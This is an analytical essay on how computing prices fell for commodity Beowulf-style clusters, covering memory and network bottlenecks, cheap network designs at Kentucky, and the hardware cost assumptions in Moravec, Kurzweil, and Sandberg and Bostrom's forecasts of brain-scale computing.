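Suppose the price per gigaflop/s of both custom machines and clusters halves every 18 months, and clusters always cost a tenth as much. Over six years, a buyer who stays with either kind gets 16 times as much computing per dollar. A buyer who switches from a custom machine to a cluster gets 160 times as much, an apparent halving time of just under ten months. The tenfold gain from switching equals about 3.3 halvings, or five years of progress at the 18-month rate. It happens only once, so the price of that buyer's later clusters will fall only at the 18-month rate.

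This probably explains part of the 4,000-fold fall in the Gordon Bell Prize's winning price. If that fall included a one-time tenfold drop, the price otherwise halved about every 12.5 months instead of every nine.

The premium that commercial vendors charged was also shrinking. Warren and colleagues estimated that in 2002 a commercial cluster offered about half the performance of one they could build themselves for the same money, compared with typically a tenth about five years earlier. If self-built clusters followed the 18-month rule over those five years, their price per unit of performance fell by a factor of 10, and the commercial price fell by a factor of 50, with a halving time of less than 11 months. Commercial prices could gain at most one more halving by catching up, because only a factor of two remained.

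Both ratios are rough estimates by people who preferred to build their own machines. The remaining premium on commercial clusters typically bought faster networks, dual-processor boards and management tools, and the Los Alamos group thought many customers would find it acceptable.

The group built both Loki and the Space Simulator from commodity parts, so the 49-fold gain in peak arithmetic per dollar over the six years between them can't come from switching to the mass market. Something else must have made prices fall faster than the 18-month rule predicts.

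### What could speed up the decline

Robert Brown, a physicist at Duke University, doubted that retail processor prices would fall much. In *Hardware Progress*, a message to the Beowulf mailing list, Brown (2002) argued that manufacturers prefer to raise speed while holding prices and margins steady. He was fairly certain that disk makers could sell a 10-gigabyte drive for $25, but they had worked for years to keep their cheapest drives at around $100, adding capacity instead of cutting the price. Memory had more manufacturers, and the price of its cheapest modules had fallen remarkably. Brown expected any drop in processor prices to come from competition and manufacturing scale more than from denser chips.

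If Brown was right, performance per processor dollar rises only about as fast as processor speed. The National Research Council found that the floating-point performance of commodity microprocessors grew by 59% a year between 1988 and 2004, which is a doubling every 18 months. At constant chip prices, this would match the 18-month rule but not beat it. (Brown himself guessed a doubling time of about 16 months, with sudden jumps when new processor families appeared.)

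The two Los Alamos parts lists mostly support him. Loki's processors cost $595 each and the Space Simulator's $254, while peak speed per processor rose from 200 megaflop/s to 5,060. Faster chips contributed a factor of 25 and lower chip prices a factor of 2.3, so peak speed per processor dollar improved 59-fold. The lower price contributed only about a fifth of that gain on a logarithmic scale, but without it the improvement would have been much closer to the 16-fold that the 18-month rule predicts.

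Aizcorbe (2006), in *Why Did Semiconductor Price Indexes Fall So Fast in the 1990s?*, found a similar result for Intel's processors as a whole. Their quality-adjusted price fell by an average of 24% a quarter. Shrinking margins between 1993 and 1999 accounted for about 6 percentage points of that decline, and better chips accounted for essentially all the rest. The cost of making a chip did not fall, because costlier new designs more than canceled the savings from learning (Aizcorbe, *Why Are Semiconductor Price Indexes Falling So Fast?*). A 24% quarterly decline halves the price in 7.6 months. Without the 6 points from margins, halving would take 10.5 months, so shrinking margins sped up the decline considerably while they lasted.

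Intel later moved closer to the behavior Brown had described. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) found in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* that Intel's posted prices changed much less over a chip's life during the 2000s. By 2006, the posted price of a model tended to stay constant even after faster models came out, according to the World Economic Forum's *How fast are semiconductor prices falling?* (2015). New buyers still got more speed for their money, but they could no longer count on large price cuts for older chips.

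Cheap processors improved somewhat faster than expensive ones, though the evidence is weak. In *Hardware Progress*, Drzyzgula (2002) replied to Brown with results from his own analysis of Intel's prices and integer benchmark scores. He recalled that performance at price levels between $150 and $800 doubled every 15 to 17 months, with the shorter times at the cheaper end. Over six years, doubling every 15 months gives a 28-fold gain, and every 17 months a 19-fold gain. He thought the difference made some sense because expensive chips tended to have larger caches, which raised the price but not the benchmark score. Faster improvement in cheap chips would have helped cluster builders, who usually bought them. However, Drzyzgula was quoting from memory and said he was no statistician. In the paper itself, he had fixed the doubling time at 18 months because the economists he was writing for knew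 "the 18 month mythology" better.

Falling margins can't speed up price declines forever. In the invented example, removing the PC chip's entire $100 margin would halve its price, but only once. Margins can also rise again, as they later did for AI chips. Reed and colleagues argue that bargaining power has moved to the cloud companies, which buy enough processors to negotiate with Intel and AMD from a position of strength. A university ordering a few hundred processors doesn't have that leverage.

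Growing volume also has diminishing returns. If sales of the hypothetical PC chip doubled to 80 million, its fixed cost per chip would fall from $50 to $25 and its price from $200 to $175. Learning lowers the marginal cost, but slowly. At a 20% learning rate, halving the cost takes an 8.6-fold increase in cumulative production. Halving it every 18 months through learning alone would require cumulative production to more than quadruple every year, far faster than PC sales grew.

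Price records alone rarely show how much of a decline is due to experience. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that when production grows at a steady exponential rate, Wright's law and a simple yearly decline like Moore's law give similar predictions. The predictions would differ if production stopped growing, because learning would slow down while a trend that depended only on time would continue.

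Integrating separate parts into one product saved money. Loki's motherboard, case, video card and processor cooling cost $488 per node, while the Space Simulator's builders bought a small PC with all of these built in for $280. However, the built-in video shared the main memory and used about 10% of its bandwidth. Integration can continue for several product generations, but it can't save more than the separate parts cost.

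The network offered more room for savings. Loki's network cards and switches cost $813 per node, a quarter of the total. By 2002 the Space Simulator's cost $728 per node, but their share had risen to 44% because the rest of the node had become 2.6 times cheaper. The newer network was much faster, but its price was now a large obstacle to cheaper clusters, which is why KASY0's unusually cheap network made such a difference. Expensive networks also made Brown's kind of progress more useful to cluster builders than it sounds. Doubling a processor's speed at the same price is better than halving its price, because two slow nodes need two network ports, two cases and two sets of memory.

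Moving to parts from a new mass market could bring another large gain in computing per dollar. By 2008, builders were already using chips derived from game hardware, which kept some of the benefits of volume production, according to HPCwire's *Purpose Built Supercomputing* (2008). McCalpin considered phones and embedded devices in the University of Texas at Austin's *SC16 Invited Talk* (2016). Their markets were larger than the PC and server processor market, but their technical requirements differed enough to make the move difficult.

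A series of such steps can keep prices falling faster than Moore's law for years, and on a graph the decline may look steady. A forecast that extends this trend assumes that the next step will arrive on time.

### Costs left out of hardware prices

Cluster builders usually quoted the price of parts, perhaps with assembly. Bell and Gray estimated that a computing center adds a factor of two to five for space, cooling, staff and support. A university department pays for many of the same things, but from other budgets, so the cluster's quoted price leaves them out.

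Electricity was a modest part of the total cost. Power and floor space for Avalon were estimated at about 7% of its purchase price per year. In his 2016 talk, McCalpin described a hypothetical exascale machine that would cost $2 billion to buy and $100 million a year to power, or 5% of the purchase price. Power would become a dominant cost only if processors became about ten times cheaper, and he pointed out that the companies selling them had a strong incentive to prevent that.

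According to the University of Texas at Austin talk, staff costs at a computing center are typically comparable to system costs. Suppose a center spends $1 million on hardware and $1 million on staff over the life of a machine. Six years later, under the 18-month rule, the same amount of computing needs only $62,500 of hardware. If the staff bill is unchanged, labor now costs 16 times as much as hardware, and the total has fallen by only 47% even though the hardware cost has fallen by 94%. If the same staff can run a machine 16 times as powerful, the center gets much more computing per dollar by spending another $1 million on hardware.

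Large clusters also need constant repair. While installing the Space Simulator, the Los Alamos group found 20 defective parts. Over the next nine months another 23 parts, including 16 disks, failed or came loose, a rate of about one part every 12 days. A failed power distribution unit also shut down the whole machine for three days. A new disk cost only $83, but somebody had to find the faulty one and replace it. Failures become more frequent as the number of nodes grows. The National Research Council noted that a single commodity processor typically ran for a few years before failing, but that a failure could be expected within hours in a system with thousands of them. Programs running long calculations therefore had to save their progress regularly, which used up some of the computing time the buyer had paid for.

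Programming may have been the largest omitted cost. Each processor in a cluster has its own memory, so programmers have to divide the data between nodes and write explicit instructions for exchanging it. The National Academies reported that moving to such machines had forced significant reprogramming of applications and libraries, and that most users still found the programming tools inadequate. Warren and colleagues had been developing their N-body code for more than a decade when they built the Space Simulator. Their original parallel version, adapted from a single-processor program, won a Gordon Bell performance prize in 1992, but they later abandoned it. Its replacement ran on Loki, Avalon and the Space Simulator, so the group could spread the cost of writing it over three generations of hardware. A new user with an old single-processor program would have had to rewrite it before benefiting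 from the cheap parts.

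## Memory and network limits in the early clusters

In March 1995, a year after the first Beowulf, two computer scientists at the University of Virginia predicted that faster processors would soon stop making programs faster. Wulf and McKee (1995), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, started from a formula for the average time a processor takes to get a piece of data:

average access time = p × t_c + (1 − p) × t_m

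Here t_c is the access time of the cache, t_m is the access time of DRAM (main memory), and p is the share of accesses that find their data in the cache. Wulf and McKee assumed a perfect cache, which misses only when a program touches a location for the first time, and put such misses at 1% of accesses. They also assumed that the cache speeds up as fast as the processor, so t_c is always one processor cycle. DRAM was four times slower than cache in 1995. If processors sped up by 80% a year and DRAM by 7%, t_m, measured in cycles, would grow by 68% a year.

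In most programs, at least one instruction in five refers to memory. If the average access takes longer than five instructions, memory alone determines the running time, and the processor has hit the memory wall. Wulf and McKee calculated that the average access would take 1.52 cycles in 2000, 8.25 in 2005 and 98.8 in 2010, so processors would hit the wall at about the end of 2003. A cache that found the data 99.8% of the time would delay this by two or three years.

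They added that their prediction was "probably wrong too", because earlier forecasts of this kind had relied on unstated assumptions that later proved false. TU Wien's *The Memory Wall Fallacy* identifies the assumption of a fixed miss rate as the argument's main error. Designers can lower the miss rate, for example by fetching larger blocks, so that a program reading memory in order misses less often. The assumed growth of processor speed was also too high. The National Research Council measured growth of 59% a year and found that DRAM latency fell by 5.5% a year. With those figures, the same formula gives 2006 as the date of the wall.

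A more basic weakness is that the formula has only one number for memory speed. Later processors hid latency by making many memory requests at once, but those requests still shared the available bandwidth, which became the tighter limit for many scientific programs.

### Measuring bandwidth with STREAM

John McCalpin, then an ocean modeler, introduced the STREAM benchmark in 1991 to measure this limit. It times four simple operations on lists of numbers much too long for the cache, so nearly every access goes to main memory, as he explains in the interview *STREAM Benchmark Author McCalpin Traces System Balance Trends* (Trader, 2016). The operations are copying a list, scaling it by a constant, adding two lists, and the "triad", which scales one list and adds it to another. STREAM calculates bandwidth by dividing the bytes the program's code reads and writes by the time taken. Many processors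 also read a block of memory before overwriting it, so the real traffic can be a third to a half higher than the score, according to the notes to McCalpin's University of Texas at Austin talk.

In the mid-1990s, McCalpin found in *A Survey of Memory Bandwidth and Machine Balance in Current High Performance Computers* that cache-based shared-memory machines typically sustained only 5–10% of the bandwidth needed to keep their arithmetic units busy. Vector supercomputers, which apply each instruction to a whole list of numbers, could load or store about one number per operation. They always cost less per unit of triad performance than the cache-based shared-memory machines, and slightly less than even the best-value single-processor computers in the survey.

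From 1990 to 1995, the ratio of peak arithmetic to memory bandwidth in DEC, SGI and IBM PC machines closely followed a line rising 73% a year (McCalpin 1996, *Recent Historical Trends*). McCalpin got 73% by subtracting a 7% growth rate from an 80% one, but dividing the two growth factors gives 68%. IBM's RS/6000 workstations kept the ratio constant, but at a much higher price.

Later estimates of the growth rates were less extreme. The first column of figures below comes from Wulf and McKee, the second from the National Research Council and the third from McCalpin's 2021 update.

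| Annual change | Assumed in 1995 | Trend to 2004 | Estimate in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor arithmetic | +80% | +59% | +50–60% |
| Memory bandwidth | not separated from latency | +38% since 1982, +23% since 1995 | +23% |
| Memory latency | about −7% | −5.5% | +4% |
| Network bandwidth | – | +26% | +20% |
| Network latency | – | −28% | −20% |

In 1988 a floating-point operation took six times as long as a memory access. By 2004 a processor could do more than 100 operations in the time of one access. The effect on real programs was gradual. McCalpin told Trader that the share of time the weather code WRF spent on memory access rose from about 30% when he examined it in 2006 to about 70% on processors from around 2015.

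### Why memory fell behind

Memory bandwidth is the number of data pins multiplied by the signaling speed of each pin. According to McCalpin, it grew slowly because pins cost money and their speed improved slowly. DRAM makers had concentrated on capacity. Computers also let several memory modules share one channel, which makes it easy to add memory but hard to run the channel fast. In 2016 a modern serial link carried 25 gigabits per second on each lane, while the fastest module-based memory ran at less than a tenth of that rate. The storage cells had barely become faster in 20 years, so manufacturers raised bandwidth by transferring bigger blocks. A program that needs only one 8-byte number from a 64-byte block wastes seven-eighths of the transfer.

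These limits were economic rather than physical. According to the National Research Council, some chips made in 2001 could move over a terabit per second through their pins, more than 26 times as much as a microprocessor of that year. Memory for graphics cards already had several times the bandwidth of ordinary DRAM. But manufacturers set the bandwidth of ordinary parts to give the best value in PCs and business servers, whose programs find most of their data in the cache. Faster DRAM would have been prohibitively expensive without a mass market of its own. Clusters used parts that were cheap because they sold in high volume, so their ratio of bandwidth to computing speed was one that suited other buyers.

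Custom machines were built for a different market, one that would pay for more memory bandwidth relative to computing speed. The Council's figures work out at a peak of about 0.9 bytes per FLOP for a 3.4 GHz Intel Xeon, compared with 2.6 for the Cray X1 and 4 for the NEC SX-6.

### Slowing the Space Simulator's memory

Warren and colleagues at Los Alamos tested how much memory bandwidth mattered on their own cluster, the Space Simulator, where they could change the PCs' memory and processor clocks separately. They ran a set of benchmarks four times: at normal speed, with the memory clock at 0.6 of normal, with the processor clock at 0.75 of normal (1.9 GHz instead of 2.53 GHz), and with both clocks raised by 5%.

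The table gives performance relative to the normal machine. The last two columns convert the two slowdowns into sensitivities:

sensitivity = ln(performance ratio) ÷ ln(clock ratio)

A sensitivity of 1 means that performance changes in proportion to the clock, and 0 means that the clock makes no difference.

| Benchmark | Memory at 0.6 | Processor at 0.75 | Both at 1.05 | Memory sensitivity | Processor sensitivity |
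|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MG (grid equations) | 0.601 | 0.937 | 1.039 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| CG (sparse equations) | 0.605 | 0.875 | 1.055 | 0.98 | 0.46 |
| STREAM triad | 0.605 | 0.937 | 1.053 | 0.98 | 0.22 |
| SP (fluid flow) | 0.608 | 0.924 | 1.061 | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| BT (fluid flow) | 0.635 | 0.915 | 1.066 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| LU (fluid flow) | 0.649 | 0.906 | 1.057 | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| FT (Fourier transform) | 0.709 | 0.863 | 1.097 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
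| SPEC floating-point suite | 0.710 | 0.871 | 1.054 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| IS (integer sorting) | 0.779 | 0.827 | 1.063 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| SPEC integer suite | 0.829 | 0.810 | 1.051 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Linpack | 0.868 | 0.788 | 1.053 | 0.28 | 0.83 |

Linpack, the benchmark used for most of the cluster price records, was the least sensitive to memory speed. The MG, CG and SP benchmarks slowed almost exactly in proportion to memory speed, and Warren and colleagues concluded that a faster processor alone would barely speed them up.

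The processor sensitivities are probably too high. Even the STREAM triad, which does almost nothing but move data, lost 6% when the group slowed the processor. This is most likely because the processor clock was a fixed multiple of the memory bus clock, so slowing one also slowed the other. The overclocking test fits this explanation, since the group raised the bus clock to speed up both. The measurements are also somewhat noisy, since FT gained nearly 10% from a 5% increase in both clocks.

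Even if the sensitivities are taken at face value, a faster processor would have been a poor purchase for some programs. Suppose a processor 50% faster had been available for twice the price, $508 instead of $254. The cost of a node would have risen by 15%, from $1,646 to $1,900. Linpack would have run up to 40% faster and MG up to 10% faster, so performance per dollar would have risen by up to 21% on Linpack and fallen by at least 5% on MG.

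Many programs were memory-bound because each node's memory was slow relative to its processor. A node sustained 1.24 gigabytes per second on the STREAM triad and had a 64-bit peak of 5.06 gigaflop/s, which gives 0.24 bytes per FLOP. By the roofline rule, a program needed about 4.1 FLOP per byte to reach peak speed, or about 33 operations for each 64-bit number moved to or from memory. The triad does two operations for every 24 bytes, which limits it to about 103 megaflop/s, or 2% of peak. Sparse-matrix multiplication, at the 0.17 to 0.25 FLOP per byte that Williams and colleagues found, should reach 210 to 310 megaflop/s. CG, which relies on sparse-matrix multiplication, ran at 313 million operations per second.

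### The cheapest balance

A machine that avoids the memory limit altogether is not necessarily the best value. McCalpin (2005), in *Toward a Grand Unified Theory of High Performance Computing*, assumed that a program's running time is its arithmetic time plus its memory time, with no overlap, and that a machine's cost is the sum of what the buyer pays for arithmetic speed and for bandwidth. Minimizing cost multiplied by time then gives

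best machine balance = √(program's bytes per operation ÷ relative price of bandwidth)

where the relative price is the cost of one gigabyte per second divided by the cost of one gigaflop/s. Take a program that moves 4 bytes per operation, and let both units of speed cost $1. A machine with 1 gigaflop/s and 4 gigabytes per second matches the program exactly. It costs $5 and takes 2 seconds per billion operations, for a product of 10. With only 1 gigabyte per second, the machine costs $2 and takes 5 seconds, which is again 10. The best choice is 2 gigabytes per second, at $3 and 3 seconds, for a product of 9.

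Buyers of mass-market parts could rarely choose the best balance between bandwidth and processor speed. In his 2007 talk for AMD, *System Performance “Balance”, System Cost “Balance”, Application “Balance”*, McCalpin calculated that the ideal for 17 scientific benchmarks ranged from 0 to 4.03 bytes of bandwidth per processor cycle. Among the Opteron servers on sale, those offering the best value all had between 1.19 and 1.45 bytes per cycle.

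### Adding memory channels by adding nodes

Cluster builders could address the memory wall by adding nodes, because each node has its own memory channels. If one node sustains 1.24 gigabytes per second, 294 nodes sustain about 364, provided each processor works on data in its own memory. A memory-bound program can therefore run faster on a bigger cluster. Twenty-six nodes, costing about $43,000, had as much sustained bandwidth as the peak bandwidth of one NEC SX-6 processor.

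Limited memory bandwidth also favored single-processor nodes, because both processors in a dual-processor PC of the time had to share it. Dietz and Mattox noted in *KLAT2's Flat Neighborhood Network* that two single-processor PCs would be significantly faster than one dual-processor PC for many programs.

Adding nodes also adds cache. When the Los Alamos group divided the LU benchmark among 64 processors, each processor ran faster than a single processor working on the whole problem. Warren and colleagues thought the pieces had probably become small enough to fit in the 512-kilobyte caches.

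Memory bandwidth per FLOP is 0.24 bytes whether the cluster has one node or 294. A memory-bound program therefore wastes the same share of every processor's peak at either size, and its owner has to buy more nodes, network ports and power strips to compensate. The National Research Council concluded that the cost advantage of commodity clusters weakens or disappears for programs that use the cache poorly and for users who need an answer especially quickly.

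### Network bandwidth and latency

Nodes exchanged data with each other much more slowly than with their own memory. The Space Simulator's gigabit Ethernet reached 779 megabits per second between two nodes, or 97 megabytes per second, about a thirteenth of a node's memory bandwidth. This gave a balance of 0.019 bytes per FLOP, so to keep a processor at peak speed, a program had to do about 52 floating-point operations for every byte it sent.

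Latency was a bigger obstacle for programs that exchanged short messages. A small message took at least 79 microseconds, or about 200,000 processor cycles, during which the processor could do 400,000 operations at peak speed. The National Research Council cites 600 cycles for reaching distant memory in a well-designed custom machine. A program that sent one 8-byte number at a time and waited for each to arrive would use about 0.1% of the network's bandwidth. Programmers therefore had to collect data into messages of thousands of bytes, even when the problem required exchanging only a few numbers at a time.

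Bandwidth fell further when many nodes communicated at once. The main switch had modules of 16 ports each. When all 16 processors on one module sent data to another module, they shared about 6,000 megabits per second, or 375 each, less than half of what a lone pair could use. A second, smaller switch served the nodes that did not fit on the first. Warren and colleagues give the capacity of the link between the switches as 8 megabits, almost certainly a slip for 8 gigabits. If the roughly 70 nodes on the smaller switch all sent data across the link, each would get about 114 megabits per second. The group found that this link limited programs running on more than about 256 processors.

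The slowdown from running on many processors varied by program. Linpack kept 80% of its single-node speed per processor on 288 processors, and BT kept 83% on 64. CG dropped from 313 million operations per second on one node to 51 million per processor on 64. The larger runs solved larger problems, so the network may not account for the whole drop. Warren and colleagues attributed most of the Space Simulator's 14% Linpack gain in April 2003 to message-passing software that used the same network better.

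Dividing a fixed problem among more nodes increases communication relative to arithmetic. In a simulation on a three-dimensional grid, each node typically handles a cube of points and exchanges the points on its faces with its neighbors. A cube 100 points wide contains a million points, and its faces hold about 60,000, or 6%. With eight times as many nodes, each cube is 50 points wide and the share on the faces doubles to 12%.

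A larger problem only partly solves this. McCalpin (2005) considered a physics simulation growing from 8 nodes to 32,768, with eight times finer resolution in time and in each dimension of space. The arithmetic per node stays the same, and the time spent sending bulk data doubles. The time lost to latency grows about a hundredfold, because there are 8 times as many steps and at each step the nodes must combine their results through a tree with 5 times as many levels. He guessed that each level would take 2.5 times as long. He made eliminating or tolerating latency the first priority for very large machines.

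### Work that cannot be divided

Some parts of a program can't run in parallel at all. Amdahl's law gives the resulting limit. If a fraction s of the running time on one processor is serial, the speedup on n processors is

speedup = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

If 1% of a program's work is serial, 32 processors run it 24 times as fast as one, and 256 processors run it 72 times as fast. The larger machine has eight times as many processors but is only three times as fast. The speedup cannot exceed 100, however many processors are added.

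Amdahl's law weakens the case for compensating for slow memory with more nodes, because the serial share of a program limits how much it can speed up. The Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory page *Benchmarks of Vector and RISC/cache-based parallel supercomputers* reports that a Cray T3E, which combined commodity processors with a custom network, needed 256 processors to match a 32-processor NEC SX-4 vector machine on a Fourier transform. A program that divides well can use the extra processors. Larger problems often have a smaller serial share, so Amdahl's law limits running bigger simulations less than it limits finishing an existing one sooner.

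### Cheaper networks at Kentucky

Networks were expensive even in the first clusters. Hill reports in *I'm Not Going to Pay a Lot for This Supercomputer!* that the most expensive single item in Hyglac, the cluster linked to Loki in 1996, was its 16-port switch. The network took 44% of the Space Simulator's budget. Its switches cost $186,175, or about $612 per port, while each network card cost $95. Large switches were expensive because they had to carry traffic between hundreds of ports at once, and the National Research Council noted that network cost grows faster than the number of nodes.

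The University of Kentucky group avoided large switches. For KLAT2, its 64-node cluster built in 2000, a conventional gigabit network would have cost over $2,000 per PC. A 32-port switch for 100-megabit Ethernet cost about $525 but had too few ports for the whole cluster. Connecting several such switches in a tree would have sent most messages through three switches and created bottlenecks near the top.

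Dietz and Mattox realized that all the PCs didn't need to share one switch, as long as every pair had some switch in common. In a small example, six PCs have two network cards each, and there are three switches with four ports:

| Switch | Connected PCs |
|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C, D |
| 1 | A, B, E, F |
| 2 | C, D, E, F |

Dietz and Mattox used the term "flat neighborhood network" for a design in which any two PCs can communicate through a single switch, and some pairs have a choice of two. The KLAT2 cluster had four network cards in each PC and nine switches in the main network, with a tenth mainly for outside connections. Its builders designed the wiring with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate designs and selects among them. The resulting layout looked random, so they color-coded the cables by switch and printed a label for each PC.

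The cards, switches and cables cost about $8,100. At more than $2,000 per PC, a gigabit network for KLAT2 and its two spare nodes would have cost at least 16 times as much, and The Aggregate's *FNN* puts the ratio at over 30. When every PC exchanged data at the same time, the flat network was only a little slower than when a single group was active, when it had peaked at 31.2 megabytes per second. Under the same full load, KLAT2's hardware wired as a tree delivered at most 1.36 megabytes per second per PC.

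Giving every pair of nodes a common switch becomes harder as a cluster grows. The Aggregate's *SFNN* describes the group's later design, which guarantees a direct path only to pairs likely to communicate often. For KASY0 in 2003, the designers listed the common communication patterns of parallel programs, such as exchanges between neighbors on a grid. According to the design output in The Aggregate's *Frequently Asked Questions about KASY0*, these patterns involved 1,536 of the 8,128 possible pairs among 128 nodes. Three network cards per node and 17 switches with 23 ports each were enough to cover them. Other pairs could still communicate, but possibly with higher latency.

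The University of Kentucky put the network at less than 11% of KASY0's cost, which is at most about $34 per node, compared with $728 for the Space Simulator. KASY0 reached 35% of its 64-bit peak on Linpack and the Space Simulator 51%, so the slower network may have reduced performance somewhat, but by far less than it reduced the price. KASY0 cost about $308 per node and the Space Simulator $1,646, and the network accounts for roughly half of that difference. KASY0 also saved money by using nodes with no disks, half as much memory, and processors costing about $100 each. Its builders had tuned their programs to work from the cache, and they acknowledged that AMD's more expensive Opteron, with its better memory connection, would do better on programs without such tuning.

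## Forecasts of affordable brain-scale hardware, 1997 to 2008

While physicists were building clusters to run simulations, a few AI forecasters were using the same falling prices to estimate when somebody could afford hardware as powerful as a human brain. Their forecasts combined an estimate of the brain's processing rate with a budget and a price trend:

years to wait = halving time × log₂(today's price of a brain's worth of computing ÷ budget)

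A thousandfold fall in price takes 15 years if prices halve every 18 months and 10 if they halve every year. If the estimate of the brain's computing power or the assumed budget is off by a factor of 1,000, the forecast date moves by the same 15 or 10 years.

### Moravec's retina estimate

The roboticist Hans Moravec looked for a part of the nervous system whose work engineers had already imitated. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He measured computing in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, and calculated as follows:

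1. The optic nerve has about a million fibers, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. The retina processes about ten such images per second, which makes ten million detections.
2. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions per detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimeters, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching the whole brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

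The last step is the weakest. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimeter square and half a millimeter thick. At that upper limit, its volume would be 0.05 cubic centimeters and the brain would be 30,000 times as large, so his factor of 100,000 assumes a smaller retina. His total also works out to only 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, which he conceded was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He assumed very efficient programs that reproduce the overall function of groups of about a thousand neurons.

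Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS general-purpose computer, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. But nobody had measured that efficiency, so the comparison only weakly supports his estimate.

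Ten years before his roadmap with Bostrom, Anders Sandberg questioned Moravec's scaling from retina to brain in the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, which also contains objections by Hanson (1998). The retina is a thin, highly specialized sheet, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. Counting neurons instead of volume makes the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as the retina. Moravec's estimate is then 10 to 100 times too large, although Sandberg wrote that it was too small. His other calculation gave 10 billion MIPS, 100 times Moravec's figure. It assumed 100 million cortical columns (groups of about 100 neurons), each linked to 1% of the others, with each link carrying 100 signals per second and each signal taking one instruction.

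Moravec replied that volume was the better guide, since evolution could as easily have produced two small neurons as one twice the size. He also thought that counting signals measured the brain's activity rather than its useful results. Neither argument is conclusive, and the three methods give estimates from 1 million to 10 billion MIPS. If computing per dollar doubled every year, hardware matching the highest estimate would become affordable about 13 years after hardware matching the lowest.

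Moravec's date depended just as much on the hardware price he assumed. By his account, the largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of 100 of the brain's power, and their successors a decade later would be more than powerful enough. He doubted that anyone would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to do what any person could do. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense only when their hardware cost about $1,000. Computing per dollar had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. If the latest rate continued, he expected suitable $1,000 machines in the 2020s.

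In a simplified model in the commentary, Moravec started with a 100-MIPS computer and assumed that the cost of computing would halve each year. Computing power then reached 100 million MIPS in year 20. The same millionfold gain would take 30 years if the cost halved every 18 months and 40 years if it halved every two years.

Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, found the $1,000 budget hard to understand. A machine at that price, working 40 hours a week for a few years, would cost about 16 cents an hour. She thought somebody would build an AI by the time the hardware cost $1 million, which brings the date forward by a bit over a decade. By 2009 Moravec had moved his forecast later, to 20 or 30 years away, because he believed price cuts had slowed.

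### Kurzweil's accelerating trend

The inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he expected a $1,000 computer to reach that rate around 2020. An appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), used 10¹⁶ for a functional imitation of the brain and put the date at about 2023. Simulating the important details of every neuron and connection would take about 10¹⁹.

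Kurzweil could use a much larger brain estimate than Moravec and still arrive at a similar date partly because he assumed that progress itself was speeding up. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted 49 calculating machines and found that speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. The 2005 appendix turned this pattern into a formula for calculations per second per $1,000:

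S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11)

The formula's doubling time falls from 1.13 years in 2005 to 0.91 in 2023. This acceleration brings his date forward by only two years. With the doubling time fixed at its 2005 value, a $1,000 computer reaches 10¹⁶ in 2025 instead of 2023. The assumption that prices were already halving about every year matters more. From the same starting point, the 18-month rule gives 2031 and two-year doubling gives 2040.

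Other price records do not show steady acceleration. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, fitted 20-year stretches of data and found the slowest progress in the 1970s and 1980s, with a doubling time of about 2.6 years. They suggested that cheap home computers with weak processors might explain the slow progress. The economist William Nordhaus, whose results AI Impacts summarizes, found growth of less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and about 80% a year after 1980. Forecasts that extended the 1975 trend would have been too pessimistic, and those that extended the 2000 trend could be too optimistic.

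Kurzweil called processing power necessary but not sufficient for human-level machine intelligence, and he expected the software to take until about 2029.

### Sandberg and Bostrom's two price trends

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed for a program that reproduces the internal workings of a particular brain, a more demanding target than Moravec's. They calculated the required arithmetic by multiplying the number of parts to simulate, the operations per part and the time steps per second. Since nobody knew how much biological detail was necessary, they made a separate estimate for each level of detail. The table below covers the three levels that participants in their workshop considered most plausible, according to Grace. The last column applies Sandberg and Bostrom's supercomputer formula to a $1 million machine.

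| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Retail trend | Supercomputer trend, as published | Supercomputer trend, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons exchanging pulses | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 |
| Electrical state of each part of each neuron | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 |
| The same, with concentrations of 100 chemicals | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 | 2052 |

By Sandberg and Bostrom's published dates, a $1 million project could buy enough hardware between 2042 and 2087 if costs follow the trend in retail computer prices, or between 2019 and 2044 if they follow the trend for supercomputers. (Grace's text lists the trends in an order that suggests the reverse, but the order is correct in her footnote.) The supercomputer dates are about seven years too early for a $1 million budget. Sandberg and Bostrom based the formula on Roadrunner, a Los Alamos machine that reached about 1 petaflop/s in 2008 and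 cost roughly $100 million, and their published dates match a budget of $100 million.

The arithmetic for the simplest level also looks doubtful. Performing 10 operations for each of 10¹⁵ connections at 1,000 time steps per second takes 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, ten times the published total. A factor of ten adds about four years to the forecast on the supercomputer trend and six on the retail trend.

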